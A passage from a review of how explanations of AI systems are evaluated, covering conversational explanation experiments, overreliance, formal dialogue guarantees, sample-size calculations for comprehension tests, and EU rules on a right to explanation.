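The protocol in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* comes from 398 explanation dialogues, which Madumal, Miller and two colleagues identified in 20 transcripts:

| Kind of dialogue | Source | Transcripts | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person asks throughout | Journalists' interviews | 2 | 88 |
| Same person explains throughout | Journalists' interviews | 3 | 30 |
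| Chatbot explains to a person | Chatbot logs | 4 | 68 |
| Person explains to a chatbot | Chatbot logs | 1 | 17 |
| Many people ask and answer | Reddit question sessions | 5 | 50 |
| Several people question one | US Supreme Court hearings | 5 | 145 |

The researchers labelled small pieces of text as, for example, a "why" question, an explanation or a counterargument. They then grouped the labels and worked out which moves followed which.

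In the resulting protocol, a dialogue can open with a question, an explanation or an argument. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification. The explainee can then acknowledge the explanation, ask a follow-up question or object. An objection starts a short argument inside the explanation. Follow-up questions can loop, as they do in real conversations, and the protocol comes with no proof that it terminates.

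Madumal and colleagues did not find the examination dialogue from Walton's theory in their transcripts. The nearest thing was the explainee's own acknowledgement. They also left Walton's commitments out of the protocol because they could not observe them in the data. In five of the six kinds of dialogue, the most common last move was an explanation, so the last explanation often got no response.

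The lack of checking in these conversations may suit the settings the transcripts came from. A journalist asks questions partly for the audience's sake, and a judge asks them partly to test a lawyer's case. Neither has to predict what a program will do next. A designer who bases an explanation system on these conversations will leave out checking too.

### Validation in a train game

To validate the protocol, which Baskar and colleagues later compared formally with PXP, the researchers had 14 people play *Ticket to Ride*, a game in which players compete to build railway routes between cities. A program followed the opponent's eye movements and predicted which routes the opponent would build. Players could discuss the predictions with an "agent" in a chat window. A hidden researcher wrote the agent's messages from the program's predictions, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study.

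The players produced 101 dialogues, and 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, moves overlapped in ways the rules do not allow. For example, a player asked a follow-up question and started an argument before anyone had answered the question.

"Validated" here means that nearly all the conversations followed the protocol. This was partly guaranteed, because the hidden researcher had to follow the protocol and close any dialogue in which the player made an illegal move. Nobody tested what the players had understood. In one dialogue, the agent predicted that the opponent would build from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player objected that the opponent was heading for El Paso, and the agent agreed. This dialogue fits the protocol whether or not the player knew why the agent had changed its prediction.

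### Explaining a personality test

*Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* (2026) examines what people say when they explain an AI's predictions. Participants at the University of Gothenburg rated ten pieces of music, and a statistical model estimated their personality traits from the ratings. Another participant, the operator, saw the estimates and charts of how the model had reached them, and explained the estimates in a chat. The study collected 35 dialogues from 74 people, but only 13 dealt with the reasons for a prediction.

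The researchers then "distilled" the dialogues by rewriting the operator's side as something a program could truthfully say. Operators mostly gave a fact and left out the rule that made it relevant. Someone who hears "you don't prefer loud music" has to infer that this preference lowers the score for openness. Some operators stated the rule instead, for example that openness goes with a taste for acoustic music. The researchers argue that a chat window added to standard methods such as SHAP may be unable to state such rules, because those methods do not generally produce them for complicated models.

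Operators also corrected false assumptions. One respondent asked "Why am i neurotisk" after getting a below-average score for neuroticism, and the operator pointed out that the score was negative. A menu can prevent such questions, but a system that accepts free text has to deal with them. According to a review that the study cites, none of 15 conversational systems could identify and correct a user's false assumption.

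Human explainers do not always set a good example of faithfulness. One operator attributed a low neuroticism score to the respondent's lukewarm feelings about death metal, which the model did not consider. Another told a respondent that a low openness score came from not liking loud, energetic music. The researchers later found that this operator had misreported the respondent's preferences, probably by misreading a chart. The respondent had doubts but replied "ok, I see", and later in the conversation admitted to having trouble understanding the score. In Arioua and Croitoru's system, the "ok, I see" would have counted as understanding, and the rules would have forbidden the respondent to take it back.

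### The illusion of explanatory depth

The respondent's change of mind resembles what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they know how things such as zips and bicycles work until they have to explain them in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar result for AI. Chromik and colleagues found that people who had seen explanations of a model felt they understood it but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly.

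*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) reports that even a scientifically accurate video can lead learners to overestimate what they have understood. It suggests giving them tasks afterwards that expose gaps in their understanding.

A language model's fluency could strengthen the effect in two ways. First, people have long treated a fluent explanation as a sign that the speaker understands the subject, as *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes. A language model can write fluently whether or not its answer is reliable, so listeners who rely on this sign may trust a bad answer. Second, as *Irresponsible Counselors* argues, a model that uses familiar examples and a confident tone can make a matter feel settled, which gives the user less reason to check it.

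Feeling informed also appears to raise trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding and trust. The published coefficients imply that the rise in perceived understanding accounted for about 94 per cent of the rise in trust. The ratings are self-reports, so an explanation that only seemed clear could have had the same effect.

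Such trust becomes harmful when it leads to overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines this as accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. For example, a doctor overrelies on a system by accepting its wrong diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) measured overreliance by planting plausible false information in a language model's answers. Seventy-seven people used the model for three tasks, and the researchers checked how much of the false information appeared in the participants' final answers. Participants who overrelied on the model often went back to its replies while they worked.

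### Five ways to explain a loan decision

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation leads to better understanding and more sensible reliance on the AI. The 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The advice was correct for 70 per cent of the applicants.

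One group saw only the advice. The other four could also explore five kinds of explanation, such as which features mattered most and what would have changed the decision. One of these groups opened the explanations from tabs on a dashboard, and another chose questions from a menu in a chat. A third had the same chat, with reminders of the features they had used in their own first decision. The last group typed freely to an assistant based on GPT-4.

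| Group | Final agreement with the AI | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Menu chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Menu chat with reminders | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language model | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four groups with explanations agreed with the AI more often than the advice-only group did. The menu chat made people significantly more likely to accept good advice, but in all four groups, people were much more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. In the language model group, people kept their correct answer only 11 per cent of the time, significantly less often than in the dashboard group. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between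 the groups.

He et al. state in their abstract that conversation can bring better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard, but their statistical tests do not support this. Self-reported understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the menu chats and the dashboard. People who used either menu chat or the dashboard did rate the AI as more understandable and predictable than the advice-only group did.

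The researchers also used an objective measure, which compared the three features that people said had influenced their own decision with the features that mattered most to the AI. The language model group did significantly worse on it than the other groups with explanations. A low score does not prove that someone failed to understand the AI, since they can know what it considered and still prefer other criteria. However, the language model group accepted the AI's decisions as readily as any other group, so some of these people may have adopted its answers without learning which features mattered most to it.

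He and colleagues suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth caused the overreliance. They did not test this directly, which would have meant asking people to explain the AI's reasoning and then rate their understanding again. Fatigue is another possible cause, because the language model group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 for the advice-only group. The researchers added the language model group after registering their hypotheses, so its results are more exploratory.

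The reminders were meant to make people weigh the evidence for themselves. This is one of the two main approaches to reducing overreliance, and the other is to help people understand the system and how reliable it is. The reminders did not significantly improve trust or reliance in this experiment.

### Conversations that improved performance

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) found clearer benefits. Participants discussed an explanation of an image classifier with what they thought was a chatbot, but a human expert wrote the replies. They understood the explanations better afterwards. This shows that a knowledgeable explainer can improve understanding, but not whether a language model can do the same.

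In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the expert with EMCEE, which they built by training LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes images and text. Their 60 participants had no background in explainable AI. Each saw five images that three classifiers had labelled identically, along with an explanation from each classifier, such as a heatmap. Participants had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new images.

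Participants did this before and after a session of about 15 minutes. Twenty talked to EMCEE, 20 talked to the original LLaVA-1.5, and 20 reread the explanation alone. The table averages the results over four explanation methods:

| Group | Correct choices, before → after | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45% → 47% | 4.15 → 4.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% → 54% | 3.90 → 4.70 |
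| EMCEE | 46% → 67% | 3.90 → 5.20 |

The groups improved by significantly different amounts. Self-ratings rose along with performance, so these conversations produced more than a feeling of understanding. The experiment provides little evidence about which methods benefit most, though, because each combination of group and explanation method had just five people.

Zhang and colleagues chose images on which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, such as ones that highlighted several distinctive features of an animal. A participant who learned to look for sensible highlights could therefore do well on the task without being able to predict any classifier's output. This habit could mislead people outside the experiment, because a heatmap can look sensible and still misrepresent the model.

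Three raters checked 30 replies from each system and judged about 83 per cent of EMCEE's to be factually correct, compared with 72 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's. To reduce errors, the researchers had used a filter to remove false statements from EMCEE's training conversations. It caught, for example, an answer claiming that a heatmap method had no limitations. But the filter was only 79.5 per cent accurate, and it did not check the replies that participants received.

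*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) also found that people who could ask questions did significantly better on a simulation task than people who received a static explanation (p < 0.004).

### Chatting or reading the answers

Neither the Roomie study nor the EMCEE experiment can separate the benefit of conversation from the benefit of extra information. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) came closer. In its preliminary experiment, one group could question a language-model assistant, while the other could read questions and answers on the topics the assistant was designed to cover.

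The 42 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with help from a model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, and it predicted, for instance, more rentals in high winds. Charts showed how each feature affected its predictions. Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback and assistance, then made further predictions without either. They also answered questions about how the model worked and where it made large errors.

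| Measure | Conversation | Written answers | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in bicycles | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 (the model) |
| Questions about how the model worked | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about where it went wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Both groups predicted rentals better than the model, and none of the differences between the groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a larger sample to change this result much. That seems too confident, since the published test implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 10 bicycles in favour of conversation to about 15 against it. Participants also used the assistance only modestly. Because they all had the charts and the feedback, the experiment cannot show whether either kind of assistance helped.

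Participants' better predictions don't prove that they understood the model, because anyone who knows that few people cycle in a gale can correct the model's error without knowing what caused it. This may explain why participants clearly beat the model but got at least half of the questions about it wrong.

### Questions an explanation cannot answer

Xuan and colleagues call an explanation "leaky" when interpreting it correctly depends on details it leaves out. Their interviewees filled such gaps with made-up answers. For example, a chart might show that an applicant's number of loans lowered their credit score. Some interviewees concluded from this kind of chart that the applicant should increase any value that had counted against them. The chart does not support this conclusion, because it shows only the effect of the current value, not what would happen if that value changed.

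Seeing more explanations did not reliably correct such mistakes. When the interviewees saw three kinds of explanation side by side, they tended to stick with a favourite and treat the others as confirming it. A conversational assistant that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people why their first interpretation was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues therefore designed Explanation Navigator to address the mistake first. When a user asks something the current explanation cannot answer, the assistant says so, gives the reason, and then shows an explanation that can.

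The 316 online participants received either importance charts, which show how much each feature raised or lowered an applicant's score, or response curves, which show how the score would change if one feature changed. One group saw only the explanation and a short note on what it meant. A second group used an assistant that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Navigator.

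Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the assistant's help. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Support | Answerable questions, importance chart | Unanswerable questions, importance chart | Unanswerable questions, response curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits pointed out | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
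| Full Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The Navigator helped people recognise unanswerable questions far more often, and it significantly outperformed the assistant that only pointed out limits. People's scores on answerable questions also rose, which suggests that the assistants did not just teach them to choose "cannot tell" more often. Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey of perceived ease would have missed a gain of 37 to 44 percentage points.

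These misreadings probably matter outside the test too. In an exploratory analysis, 77.5 per cent of the questions people typed to the assistants went beyond the explanation on the screen. But even with the full Navigator, people answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions as if the explanation contained the answers. The study also had no group that read the limits and the additional explanations as ordinary text, so it does not show that people need a conversation to learn them.

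### Reasons for the different results

The experiments disagree partly because their comparison groups had different amounts of information. Zhang and colleagues' comparison group reread an explanation they had already seen, and Xuan and colleagues' had only a short note. In both studies, the assistants gave people information the comparison group lacked, and performance improved. The dashboard in He and colleagues' study offered the same five kinds of explanation as the chats, and Kruschel and colleagues' written answers covered much the same topics as the assistant. Neither study found a clear advantage for conversation. This pattern suggests that much of the benefit comes from useful information, which a well-written page might also provide.

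The studies also differ in what they measured. Participants in the loan study saw the AI's advice while making their decisions, so their scores reflect how much they relied on it as well as what they understood. In the studies by Zhang, Kruschel, Xuan and their colleagues, people took the final test without the assistant. Someone could remember an explanation well enough to pass such a test and still follow bad advice on the screen. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* used a simulation task, which none of these four studies did, so its positive result does not contradict theirs.

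LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4 are much weaker than today's best models, which probably make fewer factual errors. Better models might improve comprehension, but they may also be more fluent and persuasive. The research on accurate videos suggests that even correct explanations can produce the illusion of understanding.

### Guarantees when a language model writes the replies

The proofs for fixed protocols rely on known moves and a finite knowledge base. If a language model writes freely, three guarantees no longer hold:

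- **Termination.** A language model can get round a ban on repetition by rewording the same reason indefinitely. A limit on the number of messages would restore termination, but the dialogue might then stop before reaching its goal.
- **Truthfulness.** A language model can state things that are not in the knowledge base, as EMCEE's factual errors show.
- **Success.** In Xu and colleagues' system, the difference named at the end is real because every earlier statement was true. A single false reply breaks that chain of reasoning.

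Limiting the language model to interpreting questions and wording answers can recover some of these properties. In Explanation Navigator, ordinary code calculates the explanations, and a knowledge base written by the researchers describes what each one can and cannot show. This design makes invented figures less likely, but the model can still misinterpret the question or describe a correct chart wrongly.

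*ABDA-NL* (2026) lets users add facts and rules in plain English to a system that reasons with arguments. A language model translates each addition into a formal statement, and the user sees the exact statement before the system applies it. A symbolic program then works out the consequences, and templates produce the explanation, so the language model cannot alter it. The system can therefore guarantee that every statement it applies is well formed and that its consequences follow, but not that the statement expresses what the user meant. A second check by a language model may warn of a mismatch, but the warning does not block the change. The final safeguard is the user's reading of the formal statement, and even experts in temporal logic misread such statements.

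The system in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) instead applies the old dialogue rules to language models by restricting which replies they may give. After a "why" question, for instance, a party must support its claim or withdraw it. A language model labels every sentence as a move, and the program uses the labels to update each party's commitments, so the rules are only as reliable as the labels. If Maria typed "fine, but the sign says 4" into such a system, the model would have to label her reply as a concession or an objection, and a wrong label could end the dialogue.

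*Grounded Continuation* (2026) adds a check on each reply. The program records the arguments made so far, which of them depend on others, and which someone has undermined. Before accepting a reply, it follows all the recorded links back from that reply. The paper proves that this search always ends, even if the links form a circle, and that the program accepts a reply exactly when everything the reply depends on still stands. If Maria showed that the city had postponed the March boundary change, the program would reject a later reply that relied on the change. But the proof covers only recorded links, so the program would accept that reply if the record did not show that it depended on the change.

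## Evidence needed before people rely on an explanation system

A developer who relies on the proof in *Grounded Continuation* also needs to know that its program records the right dependencies. Even perfect records would not show that Maria understands a reply. Before people rely on a system of this kind, its developer would ideally gather five kinds of evidence, in this order:

1. a proof that the protocol has the promised properties;
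2. a check that the software meets the proof's assumptions;
3. a test of whether users behave like the listener model;
4. a controlled test of comprehension;
5. observation of the system in ordinary use.

The early steps usually require fewer resources, and they make the later ones easier to interpret. If people fail a comprehension test and nobody has checked the software, the developer cannot tell whether a true explanation confused them or the program gave them a false one. But a proof is not essential. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, conversations with a human expert improved people's understanding even though no theorem guaranteed the expert's answers.

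### From the proof to the software

Published proofs can contain mistakes, such as the misprinted rule in Xu and colleagues' chapter or the faulty definition in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate paper. Other mathematicians, or a program that checks each step, can find such errors without recruiting users.

A correct proof may not describe the program that people use. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, July 2026) presents a program that schedules nurses' shifts and explains the schedule. It has twenty policies, such as keeping shifts fully staffed and respecting nurses' preferences. Breaking a policy adds a penalty, and the program looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty. When a user asks why a nurse has a certain shift, the program forbids that assignment, searches again and reports which policies the new schedule breaks.

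In the first example, the user asks why Zelda has Saturday 3 February off. Zelda wants her first weekly day off to be a Saturday, so the program answers that without this day off, "all possible schedules would violate policies". In the second, the user asks why Howard is not on the day shift on 8 February. Howard has no preferences, and the program would have to search through everyone else's preferences to see whether he could fit in. The search does not finish within five seconds, so the program stops it and uses the latest schedule it has found. In that schedule, Yanni, who prefers day shifts, works a night shift.

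The program again prints that all possible schedules would violate policies, but this time it has not finished its search, and a schedule it never checked might suit everyone. A note under the explanation warns that other schedules may violate different policies, but not that one might violate none. A simple fix would be to print "all possible schedules" only when the search has finished.

Developers can test explanations of a machine learning model by training the model to rely on a feature they have chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this method for text classifiers. Researchers add a word that predicts the label to the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks it among the most important words.

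### Testing the listener's assumed behaviour

Each assumption about the listener suggests a small experiment:

| Assumption | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The explainee raises every available objection | Include a statement that contradicts something the user already knows | The user lets it pass |
| The explainee says "I understand" only when it is true | Leave out a necessary step | The user says they understand |
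| The explainee drops beliefs that conflict with the explanation | Ask about the old belief after the dialogue | The user still relies on it |
| The explainee reasons correctly from their own rules | Give the user a few facts and rules and ask what follows | The user draws a wrong conclusion |

The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards which statements were false or incomplete.

Small departures from the model can add up, because many proofs require the assumption to hold at every move. Suppose a user's "I understand" is right 90 per cent of the time, and a dialogue requires six of them. If the errors are independent, all six are right in about 53 per cent of dialogues (0.9⁶), and the success theorem covers only those. A developer who finds such a rate could add questions that check understanding, as in Walton's examination dialogue, instead of relying on acknowledgements.

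### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations into three levels that researchers still use:

- Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. One important comparison is with explanations that people write for each other.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as forward simulation. The participants can be members of the public, who are easier to recruit than doctors.
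- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal definition as a stand-in for the quality of an explanation.

Proofs about explanation dialogues belong to the third level, as do faithfulness scores and DR-Arg's measure of similarity between knowledge bases. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate when experiments on people have already validated the kind of model in question. It can also be suitable when a method is not yet mature or when experimenting on people would be unethical. Most of the success properties proved for explanation dialogues have not been validated by experiments on people.

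The levels are meant to inform one another. A hospital study might show that doctors have only a minute to read an explanation. Researchers could then impose the same limit on members of the public in a cheaper experiment and look for a formal measure that predicts the results. Without the hospital study, they might have optimised explanations for readers with unlimited time.

### How often researchers test people

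In the newest count, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 617 papers on explainability from the 2023 and 2024 editions of three leading machine learning conferences. Only 11 per cent included a user study, while 56 per cent evaluated faithfulness and 77 per cent proposed a new method.

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22. This is a small check, and even a modest rate of false "yes" answers would considerably inflate a figure as low as 11 per cent. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

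Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, of which 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They read these 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, reported testing their method on people.

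This is almost certainly an undercount, because the search that produced the 253 papers would have missed any that used only the terms "user study" or "participants". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, more than four times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7 per cent, and an earlier survey they cite found user evaluations in one in five of 300 papers. The estimates differ, but in all of them most papers have no user study.

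Many of the existing studies are also weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues identified, 13 did not report the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Many measured little more than whether participants thought the system was explainable, or compared its explanation with an obviously bad one. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of their 607 papers lacked a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation, and that the participants and settings often differed from those in real use.

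### Does this explanation make sense?

In a typical small study, Merhout and Inclezan showed 12 people the explanations about Zelda and Howard and asked, "Does this explanation make sense?" For each explanation, nine people answered "yes". Most of the others said "yes" but had needed to reread it. Five of the 12 wanted more information about Howard's case, and one suggested giving all the reasons for the decision instead of the note.

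All these answers are self-reports, so they cannot show whether participants understood the schedule. Without a comparison group, the survey also cannot show whether a different text would have satisfied them just as well. A better question would have been whether Howard could work the day shift on 8 February without anyone losing a preference. The right answer is that the program did not determine this, but a reader who understood the explanation and accepted it as written would say "no", which the program's results do not support.

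*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) shows that even a small study can test people as well as collect their ratings. Its 18 computer science students rated three pages of explanations about a language model and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. The study found no significant link between students' previous experience with language models and their scores (a correlation of 0.30, p = 0.23). With only 18 students, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.67, so the link could still be strong.

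### How many people a test needs

A test on a few people leaves a wide range of possibilities open. Suppose three of four participants answer correctly, as in some groups in Xu and colleagues' study. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval contains every true success rate p that would not make this result too surprising. At the lower end, three or more correct answers would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent:

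4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.19.

At the upper end, three or fewer would be equally unlikely:

1 − p⁴ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.99.

The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from 19 to 99 per cent. For the nurse survey's nine out of 12, the interval is 43 to 95 per cent.

A developer may want to show that at least 95 per cent of users understand. If the true rate were exactly 95 per cent, 59 randomly chosen users would all pass with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. With 58 users the figure is 5.1 per cent. So the smallest test that can support the claim with 95 per cent confidence has 59 participants, and every one of them must pass. Allowing a single failure raises the number considerably:

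| Claim | Participants, no failures | Participants, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of users understand | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The developer has to set the number of participants in advance. Someone who keeps recruiting until the results look good enough will eventually pass some systems that should fail. The participants also have to resemble the users, since results from 59 computer science students would be weak evidence about people applying for parking permits.

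The smallest test, which all 59 users must pass, often rejects good systems. If 98 per cent of users understand, the chance that all 59 pass is only about 30 per cent (0.98⁵⁹). A larger test that allows several failures would give such a system a better chance of passing at the same level of confidence.

Comparing two explanations can take more people still. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

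n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 60 against 80 per cent, that is about 82 people in each group. For 70 against 80 per cent, it is about 293.

### Designing the comprehension test

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that researchers design explanations without enough thought about their practical use. The test should therefore start from what the person needs to do. Maria may need to decide whether to appeal, or find out what would get her a permit next year. A question about when the zone boundary moved helps her decide whether to appeal if she suspects the system used the wrong map, but it hardly helps her find out how to get a permit.

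*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, recommends testing explanations with two tasks. In forward simulation, people predict a model's output, and a comparison group does the same without seeing an explanation. In the second task, people look for the cause of a model's error, with or without an explanation, and researchers record their accuracy and time. According to the review, expertise can distort the results, because an explanation that is clear to an AI specialist may be opaque to a doctor.

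The group without an explanation shows what people can work out for themselves. Including such a group in the Roomie study might also have explained why one group scored worse than guessing. But comparing people with and without an explanation cannot alone show why the explanation helps. A third group could see a placebo explanation, such as "The system refused the permit after analysing the application", which sounds like a reason but doesn't give one. If the placebo works as well as the real explanation, people may just be responding to the presence of text.

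Several of the dialogue studies had no comparison group that read the same facts in ordinary text. Such a group is hard to arrange because each person in a dialogue asks different questions and so learns different facts. One solution is to pair each dialogue user with a reader who receives a written version of exactly what that user learned. If the dialogue users still do better, the benefit must come from something other than the facts, such as choosing the questions or getting the answers one at a time.

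Researchers should also decide what result would be good enough before they run the test. Baer and colleagues, for example, set the smallest drop in accuracy that would matter. Without such a threshold, a developer can present almost any improvement as a success. Explanation Navigator helped people recognise far more of the unanswerable questions, but it would have failed a requirement of 80 per cent.

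A test given immediately after an explanation may measure little more than memory of its wording. An applicant might not need the explanation until applying again a year later. A second test after a week or a month, with new cases, would show how much understanding has lasted. Some participants will not return, and if those who understood least are the most likely to drop out, the later scores will overstate how much participants retained. Researchers should therefore compare the first-test scores of participants who returned with those of participants who did not.

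Finally, the test needs cases in which the AI is wrong. If it is right in 90 of 100 cases, a person who always agrees will score 90 per cent without understanding anything. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's decisions even when the decisions were wrong. Evaluators can detect this problem by reporting the scores for right and wrong advice separately, as He and colleagues did with loan decisions.

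### Explanations in working organisations

Even a good experiment controls how much time people have and what they are trying to do. At work, someone may glance at an explanation between phone calls, or stop opening the explanations after the first week.

AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes one of the better tests with professionals. Researchers worked with Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, to test whether explanations helped fraud analysts make decisions about transactions. Popular, general-purpose explanation methods did not improve the analysts' decisions compared with a baseline. The researchers found such studies slow to run. Like the study of fraud analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, theirs measured decisions rather than comprehension.

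Data scientists who use explanations to check and repair models can misunderstand those explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this work to warn that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse.

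The warning is relevant to their own survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, each of whom described a recent project. About three quarters said the explanations had helped at least moderately. But 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 15 had trouble explaining results to end users. Only four had run a user study. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it from what they expected to see.

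Misunderstandings can also arise when one team hands an explanation to another. Paterakis and colleagues, drawing partly on their own projects, describe engineers who deliver a ranked list of the variables that influenced a model and believe they have explained it. The managers who receive the list want to know what would happen if they changed one of those variables, which they cannot learn from a ranking.

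This is thin evidence for deciding whether to rely on a system. The fraud study did not show what the analysts understood, Kaur and colleagues organised the sessions they observed, and the survey depends on what practitioners remembered and chose to report. None of the three studies followed the people affected by the decisions, such as borrowers or patients. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 82 studies with users, but only seven appeared in healthcare journals. PEIRS, the pathology system whose rules grew through its users' corrections, remains an unusually informative case.

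### A right to an intelligible explanation

A dispute in Vienna shows how an explanation can fail someone outside an experiment. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically judged her credit insufficient. When she asked for the reasons, she received information suggesting that her credit was very good.

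The case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Court of Justice ruling on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, and the company must provide an explanation even if the system is complex.

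This combines two requirements that research often treats separately. "Actually applied" means that the explanation must be faithful, and the information CK received appears to have failed that requirement. The explanation must also be intelligible to the person who reads it. The Court based both requirements on the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. It suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For Maria, that could mean telling her that she would have received a permit with an address in zone 4.

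The Court did not say how anyone should test intelligibility, or what share of readers must understand. A national court will normally decide by reading the explanation itself, and a judge who has studied a case for months may find clear what an ordinary customer does not. The ruling's purpose suggests that a comprehension test could ask customers to say which of their data the company used, predict whether a change would alter the decision, and identify an error worth contesting. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that people must be able to understand both which of their data the company used and how it used them, so naming the data would not be enough.

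The ruling also requires a company that claims its method is a trade secret to give the information to a court or a supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. An expert could therefore test whether the explanation is faithful to the system even if the customer never sees the formula.

### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to explanation. It applies to certain "high-risk" systems, listed in an annex, that contribute to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The online guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the affected person can ask the organisation using the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system's developer does not have to answer such requests, but its instructions must give the organisation the information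 it needs to answer them.

The present status of this right is unclear. In July 2026, the EU postponed parts of the Act because technical standards and national arrangements for checking systems were late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). None of the 11 changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, concerns Article 86. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions, so on paper the right already applies.

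However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply to the systems on this list until 2 December 2027. An organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so the right does not yet apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list that already exists. The amended articles do not settle the matter. The duty to supply instructions is also postponed, so even an organisation that wants to answer may lack the information to do so.

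The words "clear and meaningful" also don't specify how to measure whether people understand an explanation. Elsewhere, the amendment replaced organisations' duty to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI with a weaker duty to take measures to support such knowledge. If regulators treated explanations the same way, an organisation could comply by trying to be clear, even if most people misunderstood its explanations.

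### Labels for non-prescription medicines

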